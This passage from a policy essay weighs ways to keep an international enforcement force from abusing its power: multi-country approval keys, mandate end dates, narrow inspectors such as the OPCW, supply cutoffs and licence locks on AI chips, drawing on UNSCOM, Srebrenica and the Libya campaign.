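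That defence is plausible for the radio intercepts but not for the other operation. In 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes a Washington Post report that the technicians had hidden antennas in this equipment to listen to Iraqi military commanders. They did this without UNSCOM's knowledge, to gather information unrelated to its mandate. The American government refused to comment directly.

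Iraq had already blocked the inspections in 1998, but these revelations made them harder to restart. Crossette (1999) found in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* that some officials also feared for the UN's other disarmament work. UNSCOM's chairman, already under attack in the Security Council, announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term, and Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished. The Council replaced it with UNMOVIC that December.

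A UN panel recommended hiring inspectors as UN employees wherever possible instead of borrowing them from governments. UNMOVIC did so, and its chairman, Hans Blix, insisted that intelligence flow only from governments to inspectors. Governments may share less under this rule because they get nothing in return. Hiring inspectors directly reduces the risk that they will work for a national intelligence service, but a UN employee can still do so secretly.

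### Several keys

Some designs require several people, usually from different countries, to approve an action. Suppose five countries each hold a key. A plotter who wants to misuse the force has a 10% chance of winning over each of them, and a violator who wants to block the force has the same chance. Each holder takes a day on average to approve a justified action. If all these chances and delays are independent, and the delays follow an exponential distribution, the results are:

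| Keys needed | Plotter can launch | Violator can block | Average time to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | 0.001% | 5 hours |
| Any three | 0.9% | 0.9% | 19 hours |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% | 55 hours |

Requiring three keys out of five protects well against both dangers, unless one alliance controls three of them. Requiring all five lets any holder protect itself by withholding its key. However, whoever has custody of the weapons can eventually replace physical locks, a weakness that votes do not have.

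From 1993, air strikes in Bosnia needed approval from both NATO and the UN, an arrangement called the *dual key*. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb troops advanced on Srebrenica, a town that the UN had promised to protect. UN commanders refused or delayed several of the Dutch peacekeepers' requests for air support. Two aircraft dropped bombs on 11 July, the day the town fell, and Serb forces then murdered about 8,000 men and boys. The dual key was only part of the cause. UN commanders also feared that the Serbs would take peacekeepers hostage, as they had done with hundreds that spring. Afterwards the UN moved its power to approve strikes from civilian officials to a general, and a large bombing campaign began at the end of August.

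### End dates and outside review

Because Resolution 1973 had no end date, the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed any attempt to end the campaign. NATO set its own deadlines and could extend them. In September it extended the mission by up to 90 days, according to NATO's *Protection of Civilians and Civilian-Populated Areas & Enforcement of the No-Fly Zone* (2011). The Security Council ended the mandate a week after Qaddafi's death, although Libya's new rulers had asked for an extension, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO to end eventful, divisive Libya campaign* (2011).

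If the mandate had expired after 90 days unless the Council renewed it, renewal would have come up in mid-June, two months before Tripoli fell. Russia or China could then have demanded stricter limits. But Qaddafi would have known he only had to hold out until June.

Renewal worked better in the waters off Somalia. The Security Council let foreign navies fight pirates there, and even on land, for limited periods, usually a year. In 2012 the EU used helicopters to attack a pirate base on shore without landing troops. The authority lapsed in 2022, when Somalia no longer agreed to it. The navies kept to their task, but they were fighting criminals and had little to gain from overthrowing Somalia's weak government.

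Outside review can catch abuses between renewals. Under Resolution 1973, states intervening in Libya had to report to the secretary-general, who had no power to stop them. Brazil later proposed that the Council monitor how states carry out mandates to protect civilians, an idea it called "responsibility while protecting", but it soon stopped pressing for this. A reviewer with the power to suspend an operation would restrain the enforcer, but might also halt a justified attack before the violator had lost its bomb.

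### Leaving states able to resist

In 1788 James Madison tried to reassure Americans who feared that a national army would seize power. He calculated that the country could support at most 25,000 to 30,000 regular soldiers, who would face nearly half a million armed citizens organised by the states. An international force could likewise be strong enough to defeat one state but too weak to defeat many.

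It is difficult to decide where to limit the force's strength. Suppose ten states each have 20 units of military strength, and the force needs one and a half times its opponent's strength to win. With 30 units it can defeat any one state, but not a violator with one ally. With 90 units it can defeat three allied states, but not four. Each increase makes it harder for a violator to protect itself with allies, but also harder for innocent states to resist the force if it abuses its power.

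The states would also have to unite before the force defeated them one by one. Nuclear weapons upset the balance completely, because a state that has them can both resist abuse and cheat without help from others.

### Inspectors who see only what they need

Some tools are useful only against the forbidden activity, which makes them harder to misuse. Inspectors from the OPCW, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, can analyse samples with software that reports only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so a factory's other products stay secret. Members can also reject individual inspectors in advance and check their equipment when they arrive. Such rules would have made UNSCOM's hidden antennas much harder to install.

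They can also hide violations, because the software will miss a new nerve agent that is not in its library. The treaty's lists of controlled chemicals did not include the Novichok nerve agents until 2020, two years after attackers used one in Salisbury, England.

The OPCW has verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents and has mostly kept to its task. In 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let it identify who had used chemical weapons. Russia said this exceeded the treaty, but the new work still concerned chemical weapons, and members had approved it openly. The OPCW is still vulnerable to pressure. In 2002 the United States persuaded members to dismiss its director-general, José Bustani, who said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty.

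The OPCW has no soldiers, so it could not have overthrown a government. But UNSCOM had none either, so a lack of force cannot fully explain why the OPCW stayed narrow. A likelier reason is that all its members, including the United States, must accept inspections at home. The governments that wrote its rules had their own secrets to protect, whereas Iraq had no say in UNSCOM's rules. The OPCW also could not make Assad give up the weapons he hid. It is a good model for a narrow inspectorate, but its record is weak evidence about whether an armed enforcer would stay narrow.

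### Scarce inputs and locks on chips

Suppliers who control something a forbidden activity needs can stop it by cutting off the supply, without entering the violator's territory. This is slow, because the violator can use up its stocks first, and it fails if another supplier steps in. After India's 1974 nuclear test, the United States stopped supplying fuel for the Tarapur power station because India would not open all its nuclear sites to inspectors. France took over the supply in the early 1980s.

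A supplier that controls an input can also use it to bargain over other things. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China on security grounds, but in August 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell some restricted chips there in return for 15% of the revenue. An international body that controlled all advanced chips would face similar temptations, and its customers would have no other supplier.

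A lock inside each chip could act faster. The chip would run at full speed only while it held a valid licence, a digitally signed message that identifies the chip and limits how long or how much it may compute. A protected circuit would check the signature. Each licence could require signatures from several countries, which would apply the several-keys rule to every chip.

The licence period has to be shorter than the breakout time. If 10,000 chips can finish a forbidden run in three days, weekly licences could expire too late, while daily ones would stop the run in time. But the shorter the period, the sooner a failure at the licensing office, or a refusal to sign, would stop lawful users too.

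Manufacturers could instead build in a fixed limit, for example by letting each chip exchange data quickly with only a few dozen others. Small groups of chips could still run existing models, but linking thousands for a large training run would be very slow. This would leave no one with a switch to abuse. But the limit could not adapt if developers learned to train dangerous models on small groups of chips, and it would also obstruct harmless work that needs large clusters, such as some weather forecasting.

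Either design can fail if the owner tampers with the chip. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some graphics cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks it accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model, and by May 2022 miners had software that bypassed the limit on most of the affected cards. Engineers would protect a lock meant to prevent catastrophe much better than the mining limit was protected, but a government trying to break it would also have better laboratories than the miners had.

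### Strong violators and short deadlines

| Restraint | If the violator is a major power | If only a few days remain |
|---|---|---|
| List of targets | Hard to keep, since the enforcer must also attack defences and missiles | Works if governments wrote it in advance |
| Limits on size and equipment | Leave the force too weak to win | Work if the force is already near the site |
| Mixed nationality, dispersed bases | Work only if the soldiers' countries are willing to fight | Work if the units have trained together |
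| Several keys | Fail if the violator holds an essential key | Work if a majority is enough and the holders are on call |
| End dates | Let the violator wait | Cause no delay |
| Outside review | Works after the fact, if the enforcer accepts it | Has to come afterwards |
| States armed to resist | Let the violator resist too | Lengthen the fight |
| Inputs and chip locks | Work only if installed before the dispute | Locks work if licences are short; cutting off supplies is too slow |

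Most of these restraints can work under a short deadline if governments prepare them in advance. Governments could also require more keys for more damaging actions. One official might be able to suspend a suspected site's chip licences for three days, while seizing the chips would take three keys out of five and bombing the building would take four.

A major power is much harder to stop. To defeat one, the force would need to be far larger, free to attack many more targets, and beyond the control of the states it might have to fight. A treaty that allowed this would make the force more dangerous to everyone else, and the force still could not safely disarm a violator with a large nuclear arsenal.
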